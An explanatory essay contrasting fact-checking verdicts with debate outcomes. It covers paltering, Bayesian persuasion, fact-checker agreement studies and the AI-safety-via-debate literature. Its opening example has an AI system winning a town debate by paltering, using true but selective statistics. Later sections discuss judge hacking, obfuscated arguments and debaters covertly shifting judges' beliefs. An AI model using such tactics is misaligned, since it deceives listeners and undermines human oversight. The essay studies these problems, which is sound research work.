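# Truth and persuasiveness: what fact-checking verdicts and debate outcomes measure

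## What a fact-check verdict and a debate result each measure

A fact-checker compares a single public claim with the evidence. In a debate, two sides argue in front of an audience or a panel of judges, who decide which side won. Researchers and AI developers now apply both tests to arguments written by AI systems, counting how many of a system's claims are accurate and measuring how much the system changes the views of the people it talks to. A system can score high on one test and low on the other, as in the following invented case.

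A town holds a public debate on the motion that its new speed cameras have caused more crashes. An AI system argues for the motion with three true claims: injury crashes in the town rose from 200 to 220 in the year after the cameras went up, crashes rose at three of the five junctions with cameras, and the company that runs the cameras took £2 million in fines. But a nearby motorway closed that same year, which increased traffic through the town by a third. In neighbouring towns on the same diversion, identical except that they had no cameras, crashes rose by a third. So the cameras prevented crashes, and the motion is false. Nobody on the other side mentions the motorway. The share of the audience that agrees with the motion rises from 30% before the debate to 52% afterwards, and the share that disagrees falls from 50% to 40%.

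A fact-checker who judged each of the three claims separately, by its wording alone, would rate all three accurate. The organisers would announce that the AI system's side had gained 22 percentage points and won. A reader could not conclude from either result that the cameras work. The fact-checker could have found out whether they do, but only by checking the motion itself.

### The two measures side by side

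A fact-check verdict is a judgement, given as a label or a score, on how well one stated claim agrees with the available evidence. PolitiFact, an American fact-checking website, uses labels. According to *Principles of PolitiFact* (Adair, 2013), a writer researches the claim and recommends a rating, and a panel of at least three editors decides. The scale runs from True through Mostly True, Half True, Mostly False and False to Pants on Fire, which the editors reserve for statements that are both inaccurate and ridiculous. They base the rating on the information available when the speaker made the statement. When John Kitzhaber said in a 2014 campaign debate that Oregon was the most trade-dependent state in the nation, PolitiFact rated the statement False. That rating applies only to that statement, not to anything else he said that day or to who won the debate. Other fact-checkers also assess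 individual statements. The Observatory's staff, for example, aim to take one statement at a time, in context, according to its *How We Observe*.

To get a True from PolitiFact, a statement has to be accurate with nothing significant missing. One that contains some truth but ignores critical facts can be rated as low as Mostly False. The crash figure in the town debate would probably get a lower rating because the speaker left out the traffic. Nieman Lab, which covers the news business, describes a harder case. Harry Reid, who led the Democrats in the US Senate, said someone had told him that the presidential candidate Mitt Romney had paid no taxes for ten years. Someone probably had told him that, but nobody could say without evidence whether it was true of Romney. PolitiFact rated Reid's statement Pants on Fire, probably because the editors were rating what he implied. PolitiFact also puts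 the burden of proof on the speaker, so a low rating can mean that the evidence contradicts a claim, or only that the speaker could not back it up.

A debate outcome is the result decided by the audience or judges, whether by vote, change in votes or choice of winner. Organisers of many live debates poll the audience before and after the debate. A side's swing is the change in its share of the votes between the two polls.

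| | Fact-check verdict | Debate outcome, scored by swing |
|---|---|---|
| What people judge | One stated claim | A whole side, over the whole debate |
| Against what | The evidence available at the time | The audience's own earlier opinion |
| Who judges | Writers and editors who research the claim | The audience, from what it heard |
| Units | A label or a score | Percentage points |

The evidence about crashes is the same whoever is listening, while the earlier opinion belongs to one particular audience. That is why truth and persuasiveness can combine in any of four ways:

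- True and persuasive: an engineer tells residents that their footbridge is unsafe and shows them the cracked beam, and people who wanted it open agree to close it.
- True and unpersuasive: in a group of 23 people, the odds are slightly better than even that two share a birthday. Many people hearing this for the first time refuse to believe it.
- False and persuasive: the Great Wall of China is visible to the naked eye from the Moon. Plenty of people have accepted this and passed it on.
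- False and unpersuasive: a stallholder promises that his tonic regrows hair overnight, and nobody buys a bottle.

A fact-check verdict describes the claim itself, whereas persuasiveness also depends on the audience. For example, in a group of 23 people, two are more likely than not to share a birthday. That claim would persuade no one in a room full of statisticians, because they already believe it. A swing near zero in a debate can therefore mean either that the audience rejected the argument or that it had agreed all along.

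### Claims, conclusion and support

People who call an argument "true" tend to conflate whether its claims are true, whether its conclusion is true, and how strongly the claims support the conclusion. In the town debate, the claims are true but the conclusion is false, and the claims support it less strongly than they appear to.

One common measure of support is the probability of the evidence if the conclusion is true, divided by its probability if the conclusion is false. A ratio well above 1 means strong support, a ratio of 1 means none, and a ratio below 1 means that the evidence counts against the conclusion. With a third more traffic, the town could expect about 267 crashes if the cameras made no difference, and more if they caused crashes, but it had 220. The speaker's best figure, the rise from 200 to 220, is therefore evidence against the motion for a listener who knows about the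 motorway, but it sounds like modest support to one who doesn't, even though it is equally true for both.

Checking more claims does not necessarily help. Heckett and Conitzer (2025), in *Designing Rules for Choosing a Winner in a Debate*, imagine a politician who wants to know whether past increases in the minimum wage went together with higher or lower productivity. The politician asks two economists, one on each side, for four historical examples each, and verifies all eight. In the paper's numerical version, there have been 40 increases, and one economist has 32 examples to choose from while the other has 8, but the politician does not know which is which. Both economists can find four examples, so the politician will see eight true examples whichever side has the better record. The fact that all eight are true therefore has a support ratio of exactly 1.

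The mismatch also occurs in reverse. Suppose an opponent of the motion in the town debate had said that the cameras cut crashes by half. That claim is false, but if true it would strongly support the speaker's conclusion. A fact-checker would give this speaker a worse record than the AI system, even though the speaker's conclusion about the cameras was correct.

Paltering is misleading someone with statements that are each true. *Artful Paltering* (Rogers, Zeckhauser and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes it from lying by commission, which uses false statements, and from lying by omission, in which the deceiver passively lets a mistaken belief stand. In its example, a recruiter has found only one suitable candidate but wants her to think that she has rivals. The recruiter tells her, truthfully, that more than 100 people applied and that the ten strongest got interviews. *The Definition of Lying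 and Deception* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2008) adds that a palterer must intend to deceive but need not succeed. Someone who had never heard of the motorway closure could therefore have given the speech about the cameras without paltering. It is much easier to establish what an AI speaker said and what listeners took from it than whether the AI intended anything.

### Motions that mix facts with values

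The motion about the cameras was unusual for a debate because evidence could settle it. Debate organisers and fact-checkers look for nearly opposite kinds of sentence. Register's *Public Debate Guide* (2016) advises people who write motions to choose topics that give both sides enough to argue. PolitiFact's staff look for a verifiable fact and do not check opinions. Check Your Fact's *Our Methodology* also rules out opinions, along with ambiguous wording.

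One of Register's sample motions is that voting in national elections should be compulsory. A fact-checker can check some of the premises that debaters would use, such as whether turnout is higher where the state fines people who don't vote, or who ends up paying the fines. Other premises can't be checked, such as whether a state may force a citizen to vote at all, or how much liberty a given rise in turnout is worth. Two people can agree on all the facts, and be right about them, and still vote on opposite sides. A fact-checker can therefore rate the factual premises but not the motion itself.

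*A Brief Introduction to the Morality of Deception* uses oysters to illustrate the division between facts and values. Even if most people eat oysters, it does not follow that people ought to. It adds that moral philosophers attack this division as often as they insist on it. Some hold that a value judgement can be true or false like any other statement. If they are right, the motion on compulsory voting has a correct answer, but a fact-checker still cannot derive it from turnout statistics.

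A motion can depend on values even if it doesn't contain the word "should". "Drones do more good than harm", another of Register's motions, is worded like a measurement, but comparing the good with the harm requires deciding how many soldiers spared weigh as much as one civilian killed. Heckett and Conitzer's politician faces a similar problem. Learning that past increases in the minimum wage mostly went together with higher productivity would answer the historical question, but it wouldn't settle whether to raise the wage now, because productivity is only one of the things a voter might care about.

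The Free Press' *A Free Press Debate on Artificial Intelligence in San Francisco* covers a live debate on whether the truth will survive artificial intelligence. At the start, 68% of the audience sided with the optimists, but the pessimists won because they changed more minds. Because the motion was a prediction, the vote couldn't be checked against the facts that night. The motion may have a factual answer one day, if people can agree on what "survive" means.

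### Four results that people call winning

In the simplest sense, a side wins a debate if it gets more votes than the other. Many live debates instead go by the larger swing, the gain in a side's share of the vote from before the debate to after it, which can produce a different winner. *Winning a Debate*, an analysis of the Intelligence Squared debates, gives an example in which the side for the motion goes from 40% to 45% and the side against goes from 35% to 43%. The side against wins, by 8 points to 5, although it still has fewer votes.

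Organisers themselves switch between these senses. In an interview with Slate (2015), John Donvan, who moderated Intelligence Squared U.S. (now Open to Debate), said that the audience votes on which side "argued the best", then that the winner is the side whose numbers change most. These differ, since a listener can admire a speech without changing their mind. Open to Debate's *What Is The Oxford-Style Debate Format?* gives the larger change as the rule, then illustrates it with a side that rose from 45% to 61% and won "with a majority vote". For an online vote in November 2026, Open to Debate's *Should We Trust Agentic AI With Our Secrets?* invited people to give their position after listening, which can show a majority but not a change in opinion.

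In competitive debating, judges decide which team debated better. Under the World Universities Debating Championships' *Debating and Judging Manual* (2023), teams win by being persuasive about what their side has to prove. Judges put themselves in the place of an "ordinary intelligent voter", who has no fixed view on the motion, does not fall for sophistry and lacks specialist knowledge. They rely on what the speakers presented unless it contradicts common knowledge or is wildly implausible, and they credit a plausible argument that nobody rebuts. Under the guidance from WSDC, the world championship for school teams, judges similarly pick the team that best persuaded them by reasoned argument. These rules filter out much empty rhetoric, but they would not necessarily have saved the town. A judge who privately knew the traffic figures would have had to disregard them, and the unanswered crash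 statistics would have stood.

In some AI experiments, the judge's job is instead to choose the correct answer. The researchers have a ground truth, an answer established independently of the debate, and they mark the judge's choice right or wrong against it. Judge accuracy is the share of cases in which the judge chooses correctly. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) gives an AI judge almost the opposite instructions to those in the Worlds manual. (RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which one AI system's ratings help to train another.) The judge must decide solely whether a debater's original answer is correct, and is told to "Ignore persuasive language". The judge may not follow that instruction, which is why marking its choices against the ground truth matters. If the town's audience had been judges in this kind of experiment, the 52% who ended up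 agreeing with the AI system would have been marked wrong.

### Why researchers score AI arguments both ways

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) point out in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* that an unreliable AI system does harm only to the extent that it persuades people to accept its conclusions or act on its advice. An accuracy score alone does not measure how many people a false claim will reach and convince, while a system that talks people out of a conspiracy theory can get the same persuasion score as one that talks them into it.

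For conversations with AI systems, researchers often measure a persuasive effect instead of a swing. This is the difference in average opinion, in percentage points, between people the system argued with and a control group. If the first group ends at 58 on a scale from 0 to 100 and the control group at 50, the effect is 8 points. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports its results this way. Unlike a swing, the persuasive effect excludes changes that would have happened anyway. It also includes shifts that would not change a person's vote, such as a move from 55 to 70.

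An accuracy percentage doesn't show how many claims a system made. Claim density, called information density in some papers, is the number of fact-checkable claims a speaker makes in one conversation. A system that makes 40 claims with 95% accuracy leaves the listener with two false claims, one more than a system that makes five claims with 80% accuracy.

The other reason is that people need some way to supervise AI systems that know more than they do, as *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) explains. One proposal is to have two such systems argue for opposite answers while a person or a weaker model judges, and to use the judge's decisions in training. The usual comparison is consultancy, in which the judge hears a single adviser, who may be arguing for the wrong answer. A system trained to win may learn to exploit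 the judge's biases instead of finding the right answer, which researchers call judge hacking. Whether rewarding wins favors true answers therefore depends on the truth advantage, the extra persuasive success a speaker has when arguing for a true claim instead of a false one. If a system convinces 60 listeners in 100 when arguing for a true claim and 50 when arguing for a false one, the advantage is 10 points. If it convinces 60 either way, rewarding it for winning rewards false answers as much as true ones.

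## When winning a debate would be evidence of truth

The result of a debate is evidence about a factual motion only if true and false sides win at different rates. Philosophers have disagreed since antiquity about whether open argument favours the true side. Economists and computer scientists have more recently worked out conditions under which it would.

### The classical arguments

In the *Rhetoric*, his treatise on persuasive speaking from the fourth century BC, Aristotle writes that people have a natural instinct for what is true and usually find it, and that true and just positions tend to prevail. When a court gets a case wrong, he blames the speakers on the right side for arguing badly, which is one of his reasons for studying rhetoric. In his view, then, the true side tends to win if its speakers are competent, though he admits that with some audiences even the most exact knowledge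 won't make a speaker convincing.

Of the kinds of speech Aristotle describes, the courtroom speech is one of the closest to a scored debate. A jury hears two opposing parties and decides whether a past act was lawful, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aristotle's Rhetoric* explains. But jurors also respond to the speaker's apparent character and to their own emotions, which Aristotle counts as means of persuasion alongside the argument, and a speaker with a false case can use both. *On Rhetoric* (2025), an introduction to a translation of the work, says he was perhaps the first to recognise clearly that rhetoric is morally neutral.

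John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859) makes a more modest claim than the one it is often cited for, that truth wins in open discussion. Mill argues that if people silence an opinion that is right, they lose the chance to exchange error for truth. If it is wrong, they lose the clearer understanding of the truth that comes from seeing it collide with error. He dismisses as sentimental the belief that truth has some inherent power to survive persecution. Truth's advantage, in his view, is that people can suppress it many times and others will keep rediscovering it, until it reappears at a time when it can take hold. He expects heated discussion to leave committed partisans more entrenched and to benefit calmer bystanders. His argument is about what free discussion achieves over decades. A town that votes the wrong way about its speed cameras tonight may still discover its mistake next year,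 so Mill could be right even if debate audiences do no better than chance.

A modern version from cognitive science, *Why do humans reason?* (Mercier and Sperber, 2011), proposes that the function of reasoning is to devise and evaluate arguments intended to persuade. This would explain why people reasoning alone mostly collect support for what they already believe, and do better when somebody else has a reason to look for the flaws. A debate divides the work this way, with each side searching hard for its own best arguments and the audience assessing both. In a later interview, Mercier and Sperber (2019) said that people consistently underestimate how well exchanging arguments works. But someone in a conversation can object as soon as a claim sounds wrong, while an audience of several hundred has to rely on the other side to object.

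Plato had set out the opposing view before Aristotle wrote. In *Gorgias*, the orator Gorgias boasts that he has visited patients with his brother, a doctor, and talked them into treatments his brother could not persuade them to accept. Socrates gets him to agree that an orator would also beat a doctor in front of a crowd, even on questions of health. It follows that someone who knows nothing about medicine can be more convincing than a doctor if the listeners know nothing about it either. Later Socrates imagines a doctor and a pastry cook competing before a jury of children, and expects the doctor to lose.

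Gorgias's patients came to believe, correctly, that the medicine would help them, but he could presumably have talked them out of it just as easily. In *Knowledge in a Social World* (1999), the philosopher Alvin Goldman judges a practice by whether it leads people toward true beliefs, measured by the average change in their confidence in the correct answer over many uses. Gorgias's persuasion would pass this test if he worked only alongside competent doctors, but fail if he worked for anyone who paid. Finding out whether debate passes requires measuring its effect across many debates.

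### What a win is worth as evidence

The support ratio for a piece of evidence also works for a debate result. An observer who knows how often true and false sides win can update like this:

odds after the win = odds before the win × P(win if true) ÷ P(win if false)

Odds are the probability that the motion is true divided by the probability that it is false. Suppose the true side wins 60% of debates, whether it argues for or against the motion. The side arguing for the motion then wins 60% of the time when the motion is true and 40% when it is false, so a win for that side multiplies the odds by 1.5. If an observer initially thinks the motion is 50% likely to be true, the win raises the odds from 1 to 1.5 and the probability to 60%. If the observer starts at 10%, the odds rise from 1/9 to 1/6 and the probability to about 14%.

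The second result is easier to see by counting. If 100 out of 1,000 motions are true, 60 of those win, and so do 360 of the 900 false ones. Only 60 of the 420 winners are true, so a winning motion has about a 14% chance of being true.

The table gives some invented win rates for the side arguing for a motion.

| Wins if true | Wins if false | Ratio | A win moves 50% to | A win moves 10% to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
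| 80% | 20% | 4 | 80% | 31% |
| 60% | 40% | 1.5 | 60% | 14% |
| 60% | 50% | 1.2 | 55% | 12% |
| 15% | 5% | 3 | 75% | 25% |
| 60% | 60% | 1 | 50% | 10% |

If true and false sides win equally often, as in the last row, the result tells the observer nothing about which side is true. The two rows above it both have a truth advantage of 10 points, but a win is much stronger evidence of truth where wins are rare. To use the truth advantages that researchers have measured in experiments with AI persuaders, we therefore need both success rates, not just the difference between them.

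The 60% debate does little good by Goldman's measure, which averages people's confidence in the truth. A listener who starts at 50% and updates correctly will end with 60% confidence in the truth after six debates in ten and 40% after the other four, an average of 52%. A listener who became certain of whichever side won would average 60%, but would be certain of a falsehood after four debates in ten. Overconfidence raises this average, so confident mistakes are worth counting separately.

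Repeating a debate can provide more evidence. If each win has a likelihood ratio of 1.5, five wins out of five multiply the odds that a claim is true by about 7.6, enough to raise its probability from 10% to 46%. But that calculation assumes the five results are independent. If five audiences hear the same speech and nobody at any of the venues knows about the closed motorway, the fifth win adds almost no evidence beyond the first.

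### How a prosecutor can mislead a rational judge without lying

The truth advantage can be low even when listeners are not gullible. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) shows that a persuader can benefit even when the listener reasons correctly and hears nothing false.

Their example is a prosecutor who wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. The judge wants the correct verdict and regards convicting an innocent person and acquitting a guilty one as equally bad, so she convicts when guilt is at least 50% likely. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The prosecutor designs the investigation, including which tests to order and which witnesses to question, and must then report the full outcome honestly. The judge knows how he designed the investigation and why.

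Suppose a judge tries 100 defendants, 30 guilty and 70 innocent. With no investigation, she sees a 30% chance of guilt each time and acquits everyone. With a perfect investigation, she convicts the 30 guilty defendants. The prosecutor can get more convictions by choosing an investigation that incriminates all 30 guilty defendants and 30 of the 70 innocent ones.

| | Result points to guilt | Result points to innocence |
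|---|---|---|
| Guilty defendants | 30 | 0 |
| Innocent defendants | 30 | 40 |
| What the judge does | Convicts all 60 | Acquits all 40 |

When the result points to guilt, the judge reasons that 30 of the 60 defendants with that result are guilty. At exactly 50% she has no preference, and the model assumes that she then does what the prosecutor wants, so she convicts. When the result points to innocence, she knows that the defendant is innocent and acquits. She therefore convicts 60% of defendants although she knows that only 30% are guilty.

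In the formula, an incriminating result is 7/3 times as likely for a guilty defendant as for an innocent one. The odds of guilt start at 3/7, so the result raises them to 3/7 × 7/3 = 1. The prosecutor has made his evidence just strong enough to convict. If he arranged for one more innocent defendant to get an incriminating result, the chance of guilt in the group with that result would fall below half, and the judge would acquit everyone in it.

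The investigation doesn't make the judge's decisions any more accurate. She decides 70 cases correctly by convicting the 30 guilty defendants and acquitting 40 of the innocent ones. She would also have been right 70 times if she had ignored the prosecutor and acquitted everyone.

A real judge would worry more about convicting the innocent. If she wants to be 90% sure of guilt, the prosecutor can mix in only about 3 innocent defendants with the 30 guilty ones. That does much less harm, but he still gets about 33 convictions instead of 30. The economist Matthew Robertson finds that even when the judge is extremely averse to wrongful convictions, the prosecutor benefits as long as he doesn't underestimate her aversion.

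The prosecutor needs unusual powers. He has to fix the design in advance, convince the judge that he has done so, and report results that hurt his case. He also has no opponent. A defence lawyer who could order further tests on those 60 defendants would clear the 30 innocent ones.

### When competing parties bring out the facts

In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (1986), Milgrom and Roberts asked when a decision-maker can learn the facts from people who all have something to gain. In their model, the parties may hold information back, but the decision-maker can verify whatever they reveal.

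Sometimes one party's claims are enough to reveal the truth. *Game Theory (Open Access textbook with 165 solved exercises)* (2015) gives the example of a petrol seller who faces harsh penalties for false advertising. If the octane content is 89, the seller can truthfully say that it is at least 70, or at least 85. A sceptical buyer reads every vague claim in the way least favourable to the seller, so she takes "at least 85" to mean exactly 85. The seller then does best to say "at least 89", and the buyer learns the truth. This works only if the buyer knows what the seller wants and what the seller could have told her. A trusting buyer can still be misled if she hears "at least 70" and imagines 95.

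Competition can protect the trusting buyer. Milgrom and Roberts find that if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed, the decision-maker needs less prior knowledge and less scepticism, and may need none. This is because any false impression hurts one of the parties, who then has a motive to produce the fact that corrects it. Gentzkow and Kamenica (2011) state the condition in *Competition in Persuasion*: whatever the truth is, somebody must want it known.

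A two-sided debate with a single winner nearly meets that condition. In the town debate, the motion's opponents would have gained a lot by mentioning the motorway. A live debate falls short on the other conditions.

The opponents may not have known about the motorway, in which case they couldn't have revealed it. Speakers at a public event are rarely equally well informed, and the audience can't verify much while listening. *Competition in Costly Talk* (Vaccari, 2021) studies two fully informed advisers with opposed interests who can misreport the facts at a cost that rises with the size of the distortion. Under reasonable assumptions about what the decision-maker believes, each adviser sometimes tells the truth and sometimes exaggerates. When their reports conflict, she can tell that at least one of them is misreporting but not always what the truth is, and she sometimes makes the wrong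 choice. When the advisers are evenly matched, her best policy is to follow whichever makes the more extreme report. Although this rule would be alarming for a debate audience, it is rational in the model because a large distortion costs more than a small one.

Speaking time also matters, because a speaker who spends two minutes on the motorway has two fewer minutes for everything else. According to Kartik, Lee and Suen (2019), in *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games*, adding more informed parties can leave the listener worse off when disclosure is costly, because under some conditions each party reveals less when it expects the others to reveal more. Gentzkow and Kamenica's own model assumes that nobody can drown out other people's information with useless messages. A speaker with a high claim density can do something very similar, and an AI system can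 keep doing it for as long as the format allows.

Competition can even reduce what people learn. In one of Gentzkow and Kamenica's examples, two drug companies each decide whether to publish how well their own drug works. Half the customers always buy whichever drug seems better, and the rest buy only if a drug probably works. Each company would sell to 34% of customers if both published and 25% if neither did. But a company that publishes alone sells to 20% while its rival sells to 40%, so neither publishes. If each company could also test the other's drug, publishing everything would be a stable outcome. By the same logic, a debate should be more informative when speakers can examine the opposing case than when they can only present their own.

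### Why refuting a lie might be easier than telling one

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes supervising AI systems by having two systems with opposed interests debate each other. The systems state their answers and then take turns making short statements, and the judge picks the one that said the most useful true things. The proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which the paper treats as something to test. If the claim holds, a system trained to win should learn to tell the truth as convincingly as it can.

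The paper's example of counting prime numbers shows why it might hold. There are 168 primes up to 1,000. Suppose Alice says there are 169, and the judge has no time to count. Bob asks her how many are in each half of the range. The correct figures are 95 up to 500 and 73 above, but Alice's have to add up to 169, so at least one of them is wrong. Bob picks a wrong one and asks her to split that half again. After about ten rounds, Alice is defending a claim about a single number, such as that 777 is prime. The judge can check this by dividing by 3, and Alice loses. With a billion numbers, the same procedure would take about 30 rounds. Bob only has to find one wrong count in each round, because Alice can't make her false total consistent with all the correct counts beneath it.

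The same pattern can apply to questions that don't divide so neatly. Asked for the best holiday destination, Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an expedited one takes two weeks. Neither lists everything relevant to choosing a holiday. But if both debaters always make their strongest reply, the single line of argument the judge hears is evidence about all the lines nobody pursued. Similarly, a beginner can learn which of two Go players is stronger by watching one game and checking the score.

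Complexity theory, the study of how much computing different problems need, makes this more precise. A judge who can only do quick calculations can answer the questions in a class called P. With a single adviser who supplies answers the judge can check, the judge can answer the questions in a class called NP. With two opposed debaters, the question becomes whether Alice can make an opening statement such that, whatever Bob replies, she has a further statement, and so on, until the judge agrees with her. Irving and colleagues show that, with perfect play, such debates can settle every question in a class called PSPACE, which contains P and NP and covers everything a computer can work out with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes.

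The theorem assumes perfect debaters and a judge who never gets the last step wrong. The rules also differ from those of a live debate. Debaters choose their own answers and may both give the same one, so nobody has to defend a falsehood. A debater can lose because of one exposed flaw. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) points out that under the 2018 rules, judges automatically vote against a debater caught in a lie. A live audience, by contrast, may forgive a speaker it likes.

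Irving and colleagues list many doubts themselves. A judge may already believe the false answer and refuse to change their mind. Some conclusions depend on weighing many pieces of weak evidence together, which is hard to do in a debate that follows a single line of argument. And if one debater is much stronger than the other, it might tell lies that its opponent can't refute. Their only experiment used image-recognition software as the judge, and debate raised its accuracy in identifying handwritten digits from 59.4% to 88.9%. Later researchers have measured judge accuracy on much harder questions.

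### Short falsehoods and long refutations

Many people's experience of public argument suggests the opposite. A speaker can say in a few seconds that crashes went up after the cameras arrived. To answer, an opponent has to bring up the motorway, give the traffic figures, describe the neighbouring towns and explain why they make a fair comparison. By then some of the audience has stopped listening. Each extra step also gives the first speaker something else to attack. If this is typical, refuting a lie is harder than telling one, and skilled debaters will make the problem worse.

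The reply in the 2018 paper is that the honest side doesn't need to give the whole explanation. It can state the conclusion ("extra traffic accounts for the rise") and let its opponent choose which part to dispute. If the full case has 1,000 steps, the debaters can split it in half about ten times, as with the primes, until the judge has one step to examine. This makes the refutation much shorter, but it works only if the judge accepts that the undisputed steps are sound, which a live audience that has just heard a vivid statistic may not do.

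A dishonest debater can also exploit length by presenting a long argument for a false conclusion, with an error somewhere that neither side can locate. Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano, who ran debates between people on counterintuitive physics questions, described this problem in 2020, and researchers now call it "obfuscated arguments". The honest debater may be certain that the conclusion is wrong but unable to name the faulty step. If one step in 1,000 is wrong and the honest debater has to guess which, it will almost always challenge a sound one. A judge who treats the failure to refute an argument as proof that it is correct will then pick the wrong side.

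The original framework assumed that the honest debater could carry out an exponential number of computing steps. For a problem of size 50, that could mean 2^50 steps, about a quadrillion, where a polynomial method might need 50^3, or 125,000. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) changes the rules so that the honest side can win with a polynomial number of steps, even if the dishonest side uses exponentially many. The new rules also allow for human judgements that vary from one occasion to the next. One debater works through the task and states, at each step, how likely a result is. The other either accepts the figure or stops the debate to dispute it, in which case the judge decides by sampling that one step repeatedly. A debater with a true claim can win at least two-thirds of the time, whatever its opponent does, provided that small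 errors along the way can't change the final answer too much.

That answers the complaint about length for tasks that the honest debater can work through step by step. It doesn't help a debater who knows the answer some other way, such as from long experience of similar problems, and can't reconstruct every step of a bad argument. In 2025 the same three researchers addressed this in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*. One debater breaks a claim into smaller claims, and the other estimates the probability of each and no longer has to find the false one. The honest side can then win with about as much computation as its opponent, but only under a stability assumption, roughly that the conclusion doesn't depend on tiny changes in those probabilities. A long chain of reasoning in which one slightly wrong step invalidates the conclusion violates this assumption, and a debater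 trying to obfuscate would choose that kind of argument.

A debater can win honestly, with a correct verdict, and still influence what the judge believes about an unrelated question. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) examines this problem. There are usually many true arguments for a true conclusion, and a debater can choose among them to serve its own purposes. For example, an AI system that correctly argues that a bridge is unsafe could take all its illustrations from one builder's mistakes, leaving the judge with a low opinion of that builder, which nobody had asked about. In the paper's mathematical model, which builds on the 2023 rules, the debater shifts its probability estimates by amounts too small to lose the debate. Each shift reveals very little about the unrelated question, but the total revealed can grow in proportion to the number of rounds.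 As a partial remedy, Holland and colleagues have the opposing debater look for a bias that persists over several rounds, which limits the tactic but gives the judge more work.

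## What studies of fact-checking show about its verdicts

To measure how often the true side wins debates, researchers have to establish which side was true, and for public claims they usually rely on fact-checkers. But fact-checkers work with limited time and evidence, and they sometimes disagree. Researchers have measured these disagreements fairly well, but errors are harder to measure because there is rarely a more authoritative source to compare a fact-check with.

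### How a fact-checker reaches a verdict

Fact-checkers first have to choose which claims to check, because politicians make far more checkable statements than anyone has time to check. According to Markowitz, Levine and colleagues (2023), in *Cross-checking journalistic fact-checkers*, PolitiFact's staff ask whether a verifiable statement sounds wrong, whether it matters, whether other people are likely to repeat it, and whether a typical person would wonder if it is true. Two editors could apply those questions to the same speech and pick different sentences. Snopes, which investigates internet rumours as well as politics, chooses claims mainly by what its readers ask about. FactCheck.org typically stops work on a claim once it appears to be true.

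The fact-checker then has to decide what the claim means. In a 2014 column, the American politician Ben Carson wrote that anyone caught committing voter fraud should be deported and lose his citizenship. Snopes and PolitiFact both later read the column to check whether he had said this about illegal immigrants. Snopes took "anyone" to refer to illegal immigrants and rated the claim Mostly True, while PolitiFact thought the word could cover any American and rated the claim Mostly False. Before the 2012 election, PolitiFact's staff began asking a fixed set of questions about each statement, partly because critics thought they relied too much on context. According to the American Press Institute, the questions include whether the claim is literally true, whether there is another way to read it, and how the staff have handled similar claims.

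Fact-checkers must decide when to stop gathering evidence. On 9 April 2021 Snopes gave a rating of Unproven to the claim that the rapper DMX had received a Covid vaccine days before his heart attack. Three days later PolitiFact rated the claim False, citing the Snopes article.

Finally, the fact-checker places the claim on a scale. Donald Trump once said he had won awards for environmental protection. He had received a personal award for donating land in New York State after he failed to build a golf course there. The Washington Post's Fact Checker, which rates false and misleading statements from one to four Pinocchios, gave the statement four. PolitiFact rated it Half True. The two organisations could agree on every detail of the award and still differ over how much credit he deserved for it. Poynter (2017), which covers and trains journalists, describes assigning a rating as an editorial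 method, not a scientific one, and warns that editors' standards may shift gradually.

### How often fact-checkers agree

Lim (2018), in *Checking how fact-checkers check*, compared PolitiFact with the Post's Fact Checker and found that both had checked only about one statement in ten. On those, they agreed fairly well about outright falsehoods and obvious truths, but much less about statements in the range of Half True or Mostly False. An earlier version of the paper, which Marginal Revolution's *Checking how fact-checkers check?* (2017) quotes, put their overall agreement at a Cohen's kappa of 0.52. Lim considered that much too low for research in the social sciences. Kappa measures how far two raters agree beyond what chance would produce:

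kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. If two raters each call half of all claims false, they will agree on 50% of claims by chance. To reach a kappa of 0.52, they would have to agree on 76%.

The media researcher Michelle Amazeen found much higher agreement. *Revisiting the Epistemology of Fact-Checking* (Amazeen 2015) looked at claims in campaign advertisements that at least two of the three main American fact-checkers had examined. A table in the American Press Institute's *Fact-checker agreement during U.S. presidential campaigns* covers 53 such claims from 2008 and 97 from 2012, with agreement between 95% and 100% for every combination of fact-checkers. Much of the gap between her figures and Lim's probably comes from how they counted. According to Ballotpedia's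 *Academic studies of political fact-checking*, Amazeen sorted ratings into true and at least partly false, so a Half True from one fact-checker and a Pants on Fire from another counted as agreement.

Markowitz and colleagues searched the Washington Post's database of Trump's false and misleading claims for 513 statements that he made as president and that PolitiFact rated Half True or worse. They found 77.4% of them. The overlap was much larger than in Lim's study because the Post had tried to catalogue every false claim he made in office, and listed more than 30,000. For the 109 statements with usable ratings from both organisations, the correlation between the ratings was 0.45, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The Post almost always gave its harshest ratings to statements that PolitiFact had rated Pants on Fire, but its ratings of Half True statements looked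 nearly random.

The authors also report almost complete agreement on whether statements were true or false. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the Post's database contained only statements that its staff had judged false or misleading. If the staff had checked one of the 513 statements and found it accurate, it would have been missing from the database, just like a statement they had never checked. The 64 statements that PolitiFact rated True or Mostly True are a better test, and only one of them appeared in the Post's database.

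In the largest comparison, *“Fact-checking” fact checkers*, Lee, Xiong and colleagues (2023) used software to match claims across 11,639 articles from Snopes and 10,710 from PolitiFact, published between 2016 and 2022. Only 749 of the Snopes claims, about 6%, had a match. The two organisations gave identical ratings to 521 of them, or 69.6%. The researchers read the other 228 to find out why the ratings differed.

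| Reason for the different ratings | Claims |
|---|---|
| Snopes has extra labels, such as Satire and Miscaptioned | 98 |
| The fact-checkers focused on different aspects | 59 |
| The claims were similar but differed in a key fact | 57 |
| Snopes checked at a different time and found the claim unproven | 13 |
| The verdicts contradicted each other | 1 |

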